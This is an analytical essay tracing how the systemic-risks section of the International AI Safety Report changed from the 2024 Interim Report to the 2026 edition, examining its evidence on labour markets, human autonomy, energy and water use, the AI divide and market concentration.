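# How the International AI Safety Report's Section on Systemic Risks Changed, 2024 to 2026

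## The report's editions and what they mean by systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such AI can do, what risks it brings and which techniques might reduce them. Governments launched the project in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. Each edition has a section on "systemic risks", which are, very roughly, the effects on a society when many people and organisations use AI at once. That section had six headings in the May 2024 and January 2025 editions, and two in the February 2026 edition.

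### Who writes it and who reviews it

The nations at Bletchley, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a common scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The British government started the work and houses the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute shares the secretariat's work with Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio belongs to. The writers have full discretion over the content of every edition, and Bengio (2024), in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, thanks the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

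Other governments each nominate one member to an Expert Advisory Panel. In 2024 the panel helped shape the report's scope and later commented on the full draft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller procedure for the latest edition. Outside specialists review early drafts. The panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then review a consolidated draft, and the writing team of more than thirty people incorporates the comments it finds appropriate. Panel members give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy, so the report's statements are not the official positions of thirty governments.

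Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members of the panel in 2024, and the OECD joined them for the 2025 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries and the same three organisations. The missing country is the United States, whose nominee for both earlier editions was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce.

Companies have also become reviewers. The Interim Report thanks only a handful of British research bodies for comments. The 2025 edition lists fourteen firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the 2026 list includes OpenAI. Some of these firms were reviewing a report whose section on systemic risks examined their own market power, electricity use and training data, though the writers did not have to accept their suggestions.

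The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies in any edition. This rule probably limits its discussion of systemic risks the most, because most of the familiar remedies (retraining schemes, competition law, rules on energy or copyright) depend on governments and hardly at all on engineers.

### Three editions and two updates

Seventy-five experts contributed to the Interim Report, which Bengio's team presented at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 after about six months of work. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, came out in January 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives 96 contributors and an evidence cut-off of 5 December 2024. Between the cut-off and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a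 note at the front asking readers to keep this in mind when reading every risk assessment. The subjects he singled out included labour market effects and energy use, both of which the report classes as systemic risks.

The same difficulty led to the Key Updates, shorter texts that appear between full editions. Bengio and the lead writers by then, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argue in a newspaper-style opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that no single yearly report can keep up with the field. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) is dated 15 October 2025. The second update, published under the series title as *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in November.

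The second full edition, the 2026 Report, appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it came out in time for the AI Impact Summit in India later that month. No Key Update seems to have appeared since then. The Australian Department of Industry still counts two, both from 2025, on a page it last revised on 1 June 2026.

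### General-purpose AI and the three kinds of risk

All editions cover only general-purpose AI. The definition distinguishes a model, the mathematical core, from a system, a product containing one or more models. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. In the 2025 Report, a model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so, and a system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. The tasks can all be in one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures in molecular biology, qualifies. The term also requires much less capability than "artificial general intelligence", which means hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly every cognitive task.

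"Narrow" AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, is outside the report's scope, but the report uses evidence about it where it helps. For instance, in its discussion of labour, the 2025 Report cites research on software that warehouses and call centres already use to assign work and monitor staff.

The writers sort the risks into three categories, and these have stayed the same since 2024:

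- **Malicious use** covers harm that somebody intends, such as fraud with cloned voices, cyberattacks, or help in making a biological weapon.
- **Malfunctions** covers harm that nobody intends and that comes from a system's own failings. Unreliable answers belong here, and so does the possibility of people losing control of an AI system altogether.
- **Systemic risks** covers harm that comes from widespread use. A firm may replace its translators with software that works exactly as its makers intended, in the hands of a manager who wishes nobody ill, and the translators are still out of work.

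The table gives the headings under systemic risks in each edition.

| Interim Report, May 2024 (section 4.3) | 2025 Report, January 2025 (section 2.3) | 2026 Report, February 2026 (section 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | none |
| Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | none |
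| Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | none |
| Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | none |
| Copyright | Risks of copyright infringement | none |
| none | none | Risks to human autonomy |

Between the first two editions, the section's headings barely changed, but its text roughly tripled in length. The 2025 section fills 39 pages, with eleven on the environment, more than on any other subject. The 2026 section fills twelve pages, with five on labour markets and seven on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them.

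The cut also removed the separate heading on bias from the category of malfunctions. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues attribute the narrower scope to their focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 Report had also addressed, but does not mention the AI divide or market concentration, the other two headings that were removed.

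### What changed in the form of each part in January 2025

In the Interim Report, each part opens with a box of "key information" containing two to four bullet points, followed by ordinary prose. The 2025 Report keeps these boxes but makes them longer, and the one on the environment grew from two points to six.

A list of key definitions now follows the box. Some entries are basic, such as "data centre", but others define terms that an argument depends on. The environment part defines the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because greater efficiency has made it cheaper. Without that idea, a reader could easily assume that more efficient chips mean lower emissions. The part on the AI divide defines "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of people who label data and do similar tasks for AI developers.

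Further down, a passage beginning "Since the publication of the Interim Report" describes the new evidence. The one on labour markets cites new surveys of how many people use AI at work, while the one on market concentration mainly reports that the earlier consensus still holds. These passages help in comparing editions because they show what the writers think has changed, but they are incomplete because they focus on additions. For example, "Global AI divide" became "Global AI R&D divide", which moves the emphasis from who benefits from AI to who develops it. The corresponding passage doesn't explain the new name. Finding what the writers removed or reworded requires comparing the two texts directly.

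Each part then closes with the same two kinds of paragraph. One covers the main gaps in the evidence, which for labour markets are the long-run effects on jobs and wages, the shortage of data from outside the United States, and the question of which measures actually protect workers. The other describes the challenges for policymakers but, because of the rule against recommendations, does not propose solutions. On market concentration, for example, the International AI Safety Report notes that public money may help small AI firms grow, and that growth makes them attractive for the dominant companies to buy.

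In his foreword, Bengio says the restructuring was meant to make the report more useful to policymakers. It also made the report easier to check, because readers can see whether a later edition fills the gaps stated in an earlier one.

### What "systemic" means

The Interim Report opens its section on systemic risks with labour markets and does not define the term there. It comes closest to a definition in the executive summary, which links systemic risks to the "widespread development and adoption" of general-purpose AI. The part on market concentration uses the singular, "systemic risk", in a narrower sense that is familiar from banking and does not cover job losses or carbon emissions. In this sense, the risk is that many institutions that depend on one component will all fail together if it fails.

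The 2025 Report opens the section with a note that adopts the wider sense. It defines systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". The definition is quoted from "Advancing the Field of Systemic AI Safety: Grants Open", a 2024 web page by the UK AI Safety Institute, which also houses the report's secretariat. There is nothing improper in using a call for research proposals, and a funder does need to tell applicants what it will fund. But a phrase from a grants page carries less weight than a concept that researchers have debated and refined, and it falls far short of the writers' own standard for sources, which is an original contribution that engages with the literature and answers objections.

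The note also warns that the EU's AI Act defines the term differently. Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A separate article on which models the rules cover presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Bengio and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs of the previous year had used about five times that amount.

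Bengio et al. conflate these two provisions. They say the Act applies the term to models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as training compute and number of users. Although this is a fair account of how the law classifies models, it poorly describes how the law defines the risk.

The Act ties systemic risk to what the most capable models can do, while the British phrase covers risks beyond the capabilities of any single model. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is a natural candidate for systemic risk under the Act, but the report classes that danger as malicious use. If thousands of firms replaced junior staff with a cheap model trained with far less computing power than the threshold, the report would treat the lost jobs as a systemic risk, but the Act's presumption would not apply to the model. Anyone who carries a finding about "systemic risks"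 from the report into a discussion of European law, or vice versa, is likely to be talking about a different kind of risk.

Not all of the report's own headings fit the January 2025 definition either. Labour markets fit it well. Privacy fits less well, because one of the main worries is that a single model may reveal personal details from its training data, which is a defect of the model however few people use it. Copyright also fits less well, because the problem begins when a developer collects the training data, before any model is deployed. The mismatch probably arose because the six headings were already in place in May 2024, and the report added a definition to cover them eight months later.

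The categories also partly overlap. A bug in a widely used model is a malfunction, and it becomes a systemic risk once hospitals and banks all depend on that model. In their discussion of loss of control, Bengio et al. note that AI could have catastrophic consequences even if people never lose control of it, and they refer to the report's sections on malicious use and on market concentration and single points of failure for ways this could happen.

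## Work and human autonomy: projections, experiments and employment data

The 2026 Report keeps only one of the six original subjects, labour markets. The evidence includes projections of what AI could do to jobs, experiments on how fast people work with it, and data on what has happened to pay and employment. The results often seem to conflict, mostly because the studies measure different things.

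### Projections

The most prominent estimates, used in all three editions, come from Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, where fewer people do mainly mental work. These figures measure exposure to AI, which the Interim Report explained could mean either that AI automates substantial parts of a job or that it complements the work and changes how people do it. The 2025 edition drops this explanation, and the 2026 edition restores a version of it. The IMF economists also estimated that AI might harm about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies and make the other half more productive. All three editions leave this out of their passages on exposure, although a minister reading the 60% figure would want to know it.

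Several things have to happen before AI eliminates a job that is exposed to it. The software has to be cheap enough. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision could technically do. Firms then have to reorganise their work around the software, which took decades with some earlier technologies. Finally, demand for what firms produce has to grow more slowly than output per worker, so that they need fewer people.

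The effect of automation on pay and employment also depends on which tasks software takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work first appeared in the series in October 2025, found that automating the expert tasks in an occupation lets more people do it, at lower pay. Satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi driving because drivers no longer had to know the streets. Automating the novice tasks instead raises pay for the workers who remain but reduces their number.

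The wording on extreme scenarios changed much more than the exposure estimates did. In May 2024, the Interim Report said, without a reference, that economists considered a dramatic fall in labour demand "relatively fringe". The January 2025 report dropped that phrase. It called the claim that automation might largely eliminate the availability of work "controversial", and said the effects "would likely be profound" if AI outperformed humans on many complex tasks. The 2026 Report presents an ordinary disagreement, in which some economists predict modest effects and others expect much lower wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks.

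These statements are compatible, because "fringe" describes how many economists expect the scenario and "profound" describes what would follow if a condition held. The Interim Report had already described collapsing wages and severe unemployment under a similar condition. Still, the scenario went from a fringe view to one side of an open debate, and new evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. On a future with little work, the 2025 report cites a 2020 book by Daniel Susskind and two papers that Anton Korinek co-wrote, one from 2022 and one from early 2024, all published before the Interim Report. The new evidence in January 2025 concerned adoption and productivity, and none of the labour sections cites a poll of economists.

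The wording may have changed partly because Sam Manning, a co-author of one of the main exposure studies, joined the writing group for the 2025 edition. The later wording is probably better, because the conditional claim follows from published economic models, while "relatively fringe" was an unsourced claim about how many economists held the view. But the new wording is not evidence that economists changed their minds.

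The 2025 Report also added a paragraph on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Agents could automate whole workflows, where earlier systems automated single tasks, and would need less of a supervisor's time, so employers would have a stronger reason to adopt them. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agents completed 30% of 175 workplace tasks in a simulated small software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation. The best model succeeded at 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what employers can automate at the end of 2026.

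### Experiments

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured the 14% gain in customer service at a software company that gave its support staff an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. The 14% is the average increase in problems resolved per hour across 5,179 workers. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved.

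The coding result comes from a randomised trial by Sida Peng and colleagues. They hired 95 programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. That group finished 55.8% faster. The task was short and self-contained, with no existing code to understand. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The 2025 writers call the task "illustrative" and mark the reference as company research, but a reader could easily mistake 55.8% for the speedup in programming generally.

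Later experiments on AI and developer productivity had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues cite workplace experiments at several large companies, in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and a trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on large codebases they knew well. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. By 2026, they could also draw on a review of many such studies, which found typical gains of 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments.

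None of these figures shows how many people an employer will need, because that depends on the amount of work, which the experiments hold fixed or leave out. If support staff resolve 14% more problems per hour, the company needs about 12% fewer staff hours when the number of problems stays the same, but just as many hours as before if better service brings in 14% more enquiries.

The evidence on income inequality is mixed. Several experiments found that the least experienced workers gained most, which should narrow pay gaps within an occupation. But exposure to AI peaks at a salary of about $90,000 in the United States, so the gains may go mainly to occupations that already pay well. In one simulation cited in the 2024 and 2025 editions, AI widens the pay gap between high-paid and low-paid occupations in rich countries by 10% within ten years. Automation could also shift income from wages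 to the owners of capital. Labour's share of income fell by about six percentage points worldwide between 1980 and 2022, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. The 2026 Report keeps the concern about inequality but drops both the 10% estimate and the figure for labour's share. Its labour section also leaves out the finding that novices gain most, which makes the outlook for inequality appear more one-sided than the evidence is.

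One study cited in the 2025 Report has since been discredited. The writers cite it, as reference 713, to support a remark about "large productivity impacts of narrow AI systems on scientific discovery", which they suggest general-purpose AI could amplify. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) described a randomised introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large American company. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the output of the best researchers nearly doubled.

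Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he posted the paper in November 2024. MIT disowned it in May 2025, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because Toner-Rodgers had not requested this himself, despite being told to. The MIT economists Autor and Daron Acemoglu, who had raised concerns about the paper, said publicly that nobody should rely on its findings. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the 2025 Report.

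MIT's review began in February 2025, after the report was published, so the writers could not have known about it. But they did cite a preprint that was at most a few weeks old at their cut-off date. The damage is small because the study supported only one tentative sentence about research and development, and no judgement about jobs. The 2026 labour section makes no similar claim.

### Surveys and employment records

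The first signs of lost work came from freelancers. The Interim Report mentions lower employment and earnings for freelance writers, editors and proofreaders after the release of ChatGPT. The 2025 Report adds numbers from a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, which compared freelancers on a large online platform before and after the release, using less affected occupations as the control group. Four months after the release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Freelancers can lose work faster than employees, whose employers have to dismiss them or wait for them to leave, so the platform is useful for spotting early effects but a doubtful basis for estimating the effect on ordinary jobs. The 2026 Report cites newer research showing that demand for freelance writing and translation had dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning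 programming had risen by 24%.

Adoption spread quickly among employees. In a US survey cited in the 2025 Report, more than 24% of workers used generative AI at least once a week and one in nine used it daily at work. In another survey, of more than 15,000 workers in 16 countries, 55% used it weekly, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who is surveyed. According to the 2026 Report, 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024 and 46% did by mid-2025. The 46% counts all users, not just weekly users, so comparing it with the earlier 24% doesn't show that use doubled.

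In a US business survey, 27% of firms that used AI said it had replaced tasks that workers used to do, but only 5% said it had changed the number of people they employed. More than half of those changes were increases, so fewer than 2.5% of AI-using firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, defined AI broadly, and counted firms, so it doesn't show how many jobs were involved.

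The Key Update of October 2025 was the first report in the series to cite national studies of employment, and it concluded that aggregate effects "remain limited". Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect on either, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Bharat Chandar compared US occupations with more and less exposure to AI and found no clear difference in overall employment. The Danish study is stronger in one respect, because Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used AI, whereas exposure only indicates that they could.

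Chandar also co-wrote the best-known study that found harm. He, Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This is compatible with Chandar's other result, because young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and their losses can be too small to show in a national total.

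This finding seems to conflict with the experiments, in which novices gained the most from AI. One possible explanation, from Autor and Thompson's work, is that if AI does the tasks firms used to give to beginners, a beginner with AI may be more productive than before, but firms may still want fewer beginners. The finding could also be explained by rising interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, which happened at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The payroll study controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, which deals with part of this problem but probably not all of it.

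The 2026 Report keeps both findings and adds a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. It describes the early evidence as mixed, with little effect on total employment but concentrated effects on certain jobs and on junior workers, which was a fair reading in February 2026.

The studies that found no overall effect used data from 2025 or earlier, so they do not describe the labour market at the end of 2026. If white-collar employment has since fallen below its earlier trend, that alone would not overturn their findings, because high interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could also explain the fall.

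If the damage occurs in hiring, some of the 2025 Report's evidence on harm applies less directly, because it describes people who lost jobs, and graduates who never got a first job may not fare the same way. The 2025 Report cites studies in which people who lost a job earned 5–30% less for as long as 20 years, and their risk of dying rose by 50–100% in the first year. The 2026 Report omits these figures.

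### From worker monitoring to human autonomy

The 2025 Report has no section on human autonomy, but two passages in its labour section anticipate one. The first describes software that assigns work and monitors staff as a risk to "worker autonomy" that general-purpose AI could worsen by combining more kinds of data. The second cites an experiment in which knowledge workers used ChatGPT for tasks outside their expertise. They performed better with it but mostly did not retain the skills without it.

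The October 2025 Key Update added a heading on AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional or social contact. It notes that some services report tens of millions of active users. It mentions possible relief from loneliness and depression, but also emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm.

The 2026 Report discusses skill loss and AI companions together under human autonomy, which it describes as a capacity for self-rule. This requires values of one's own, the freedom to act on them, and enough understanding and self-control to do so. The 2025 Report had used the word "autonomy" in connection with monitoring by employers, which the new section does not mention. One proposed remedy is for organisations to test their employees periodically for over-reliance on AI.

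The main study on skill loss concerns doctors. Bengio and colleagues say that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The figure matches a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, so "6%" understates the decline.

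But the study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed. The software was also narrow AI, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. A second study, with 666 participants, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. The participants rated themselves, however, and people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

The evidence on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary information, is firmer. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer errors, but this is only a correlation because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Another study found that people who wrote with a chatbot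 shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. It is less clear how long such effects last and how much they depend on the task or on who is accountable for errors.

Studies of AI companions have conflicting results. Some associate heavy use with more loneliness, greater dependence and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence. Lonely people may seek out companions, which would produce the association with loneliness even if the chatbots did no harm. Few studies follow users long enough to tell whether heavy use causes these problems.

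OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment and 0.07%, or about 490,000 of some 700 million, show signs of psychosis or mania. The company inferred these signs from conversations, without diagnosing anyone, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, although they consider it possible that chatbots amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

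Nearly all of this evidence is about individuals. The risk would be systemic if many people's judgement deteriorated at once, for example to the point where staff in critical sectors could no longer oversee the AI systems they depend on. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say researchers have no empirical methods for detecting them.

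## Energy, markets, privacy and copyright: estimates and records

There are few experiments on the five subjects that lost their headings in 2026. The evidence is mostly company disclosures, market data, engineering estimates and legal records, so much of it comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. Energy has more figures than the other four subjects, but they vary greatly.

### The energy in one training run

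Bengio's Interim Report roughly estimates how much electricity it might one day take to train a single model. It starts with the largest training runs of 2023, which used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each, and assumes that they ran on H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chips, and that each chip drew 1,400 watts including cooling. This gives about 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh) per run.

The result also depends on the speed of the chip, which the writers don't state. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the number format that developers usually train with. The sum works if the chip manages half of that:

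- 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations ÷ 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second = 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds
- 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds × 1,400 watts = 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, or about 39 GWh

Half is slightly generous. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model, and at 40% the run would take about 49 GWh.

The next step, tripling the energy every year until the end of the decade, affects the result far more. Seven triplings multiply it by 2,187, which turns 40 GWh into about 87 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of GWh). This is rounded to 90 TWh, which is over half of what all US data centres used in 2022. Six triplings would give 29 TWh, and seven years of doubling would give 5 TWh.

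The Interim Report doesn't explain the tripling, but it probably comes from two other figures in the same section. Computing power for training grows about fourfold a year, and the energy efficiency of computation improves by 26% a year. Dividing 4 by 1.26 gives 3.2. The 2025 edition describes the second figure as a 26% yearly reduction in energy per unit of computation, and multiplying 4 by 0.74 gives 3.0. After seven years, the first wording leads to 130 TWh and the second to 80 TWh.

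The calculation also assumes that developers can find the money, chips and electricity for seven more years of such growth. A run of 87 TWh would draw an average of 10 gigawatts over a year, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, or 40 gigawatts over three months. The executive summary of the same edition lists local energy capacity as a possible bottleneck. The edition presents the 90 TWh as what would follow if the growth continued. The figure is a poor forecast, but it helps show that the growth probably can't continue.

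### Estimates for the whole sector

The environment section of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* drops this calculation and uses estimates for the whole sector. Data centres and data transmission networks cause about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI accounts for 10–28% of data centres' energy use. Multiplying these figures puts AI's share of energy-related emissions at 0.1–0.28%. Its share of all emissions, including those from farming and industrial processes, is 0.06–0.17%.

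This multiplication isn't quite valid because the 1% includes transmission networks, while the 10–28% refers to data centres alone. The networks used about as much electricity in 2022 (260–360 TWh) as data centres did (240–340 TWh), so if AI causes little of the network traffic, its share of emissions could be about half the calculated figure. The emissions figure also dates from 2020, before the boom in generative AI, which tends to make the estimate too low.

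On this basis, the International AI Safety Report calls general-purpose AI a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to environmental impacts. The Interim Report had warned that AI could become the largest user of data centre electricity. The two judgements are compatible, but the later one covers the current size of the problem as well as how it may develop. The later report also had better evidence of growth. Google reported emissions of 14.3 million tonnes in 2023, up 13% in a year and 48% since 2019, and attributed the rise to data centres and the use of AI in its products. Baidu reported that language models posed "severe challenges" to its plans for greener data centres.

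Another addition is the finding that using AI takes more energy than training it. A single query needs little electricity, but people make many of them. Google and Meta reported in 2022 that use accounted for 60–70% of the energy their AI workloads consumed. Much of that AI ranked search results and recommended posts, so the share may differ for chatbots. If it is similar, the Interim Report's calculation left out most of AI's energy use. The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act would also miss most of it because, as the 2025 Report notes, they focus on training.

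Forecasts of data centres' electricity use remained poor. The 2025 edition gives a range of 270 to 930 TWh for US data centres in 2030, a gap of 660 TWh, or more than a tenth of all the electricity the country used in 2022. It also warns against extrapolating from past growth rates. Internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, but data centres' electricity use rose by only 6% because the equipment became much more efficient.

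The 2025 Report cites an estimate, which now looks too high, that data centre electricity demand would rise from 460 TWh in 2022 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. The 460 TWh seems to include cryptocurrency mining, which the report counts separately elsewhere. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, and another year of growth at 2025's rate of 17% would bring it to only about 570 TWh.

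The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of electricity demand. The top of the American range, 930 TWh, therefore looks very unlikely, because it would leave almost nothing for data centres in other countries. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 in a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

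Electricity use is growing faster in AI-focused data centres than in the data centre sector as a whole. It rose by 50% in AI-focused data centres in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects these data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. In the Interim Report's calculation, the electricity used by the largest training run triples every year. A single run's consumption can grow faster than the sector's for a while, but an 87 TWh run would take about 9% of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

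Efficiency is improving much faster than the 26% a year given in the safety reports, at least for a fixed task. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has fallen by a factor of ten or more annually in recent years. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people have also started using AI for video generation, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. This goes beyond the rebound effect discussed in the 2025 report, because people are not only using AI more but also using it for tasks that take more energy.

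The choice of power source has also changed. The 2025 Report describes technology firms turning to nuclear power, including Microsoft's deal to reopen a plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 2026, American developers who could not get a grid connection quickly were planning their own gas plants. The IEA estimates that 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030. It also projects that data centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity. The description "moderate but rapidly growing" still fits, although the effects are much larger in some places than others. In Ireland, data centres already used more than 20% of all electricity in 2023.

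### Water

The Interim Report cites a prediction that AI's water consumption could reach "billions of cubic metres" by 2027. The 2025 edition gives the amount as "trillions of litres". A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the two amounts are of the same order of magnitude and the forecast did not get worse.

The prediction may be too high in both editions. It probably comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, in which Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated that AI would withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027. Withdrawal is all the water that power plants and data centres take in, most of which they return. Consumption is the part they don't return, mainly because it evaporates, and the same researchers put it at roughly a tenth of withdrawal. The 2025 Report explains this distinction, then gives the withdrawal estimate as consumption in the same paragraph.

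It also compares the 10,561 million litres of water that an Intel chip factory in Arizona withdrew in 2023 with the yearly use of over 200,000 households. The comparison assumes that a household uses 144 litres a day, which is about what one person uses in Europe. The factory consumed only 1,896 million litres of the water it withdrew, and most of Intel's chips do not run AI. The description of the trade-offs is better supported. For instance, recycling water takes energy, and a nuclear plant emits almost no carbon but needs more cooling water than a gas plant.

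### The AI divide

The most important new evidence in the section on the AI divide is that the cost of training state-of-the-art models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years and could pass $1 billion by 2027. A chart in the next section gives the cost as $930 for the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is growth of nearly eightfold a year, but the 2017 model was a small research project, so the two- to threefold rate is a better guide to how fast leading developers' costs have risen.

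Developers in the United States produced 56% of notable AI models in 2023. The Interim Report's figure for American institutions in 2022 was 54%, but it covered only large language and multimodal models, so the two figures don't show a trend. Such counts also weight minor and leading models equally, which probably makes the divide between countries look smaller than it is.

The International AI Safety Report became more pessimistic about the divide. In May 2024, it said the divide "could become even larger". In January 2025, it said further widening was likely and that attempts to close the divide had not succeeded. The claim about those attempts is stronger than the report's evidence, because the report also says the effects of training programmes and infrastructure investment in poorer countries are unclear. It mentions one sign of improvement, a 263% rise in India's concentration of skilled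 AI workers since 2016.

Poorer countries contribute labour, much of it ghost work such as labelling data. The Interim Report emphasised the low mobility, erratic schedules and disturbing content that these workers face. The later edition adds that the content can cause post-traumatic stress disorder and that platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour, but also acknowledges that the work gives people opportunities. Neither edition estimates how many people do this work or what they earn, so it is hard to tell whether the harms outweigh the opportunities.

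Spending has since risen far beyond the cost of a training run. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects their investment to rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to at least $700 billion for the year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, give researchers elsewhere a cheaper way to enter the field. But the 2025 report counts reliance on foreign models as part of the problem, and a downloaded model may still work badly in languages that its developer neglected.

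### Market concentration and single points of failure

The judgement that a few companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI did not change. The 2025 Report attributes their dominance to high entry costs, economies of scale and the data companies collect from their users. Developers can spread the one-off cost of training over all their customers, so large developers have lower costs per customer than small ones.

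The section newly reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 67% of cloud computing services. This is good evidence that smaller AI developers depend on a few suppliers. But it doesn't show that the same companies control the market for AI models, because the cloud also hosts shops, banks and video services. The section gives no market shares for AI models, although its main claim is about them.

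A single point of failure makes simultaneous failures more likely, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose ten banks each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all ten models will practically never fail on the same day. If the banks share one of these models, a failure will affect all ten at once, on average one day in a hundred. The Interim Report also described how banks that use one model and make similar trades could destabilise markets even while the software runs normally.

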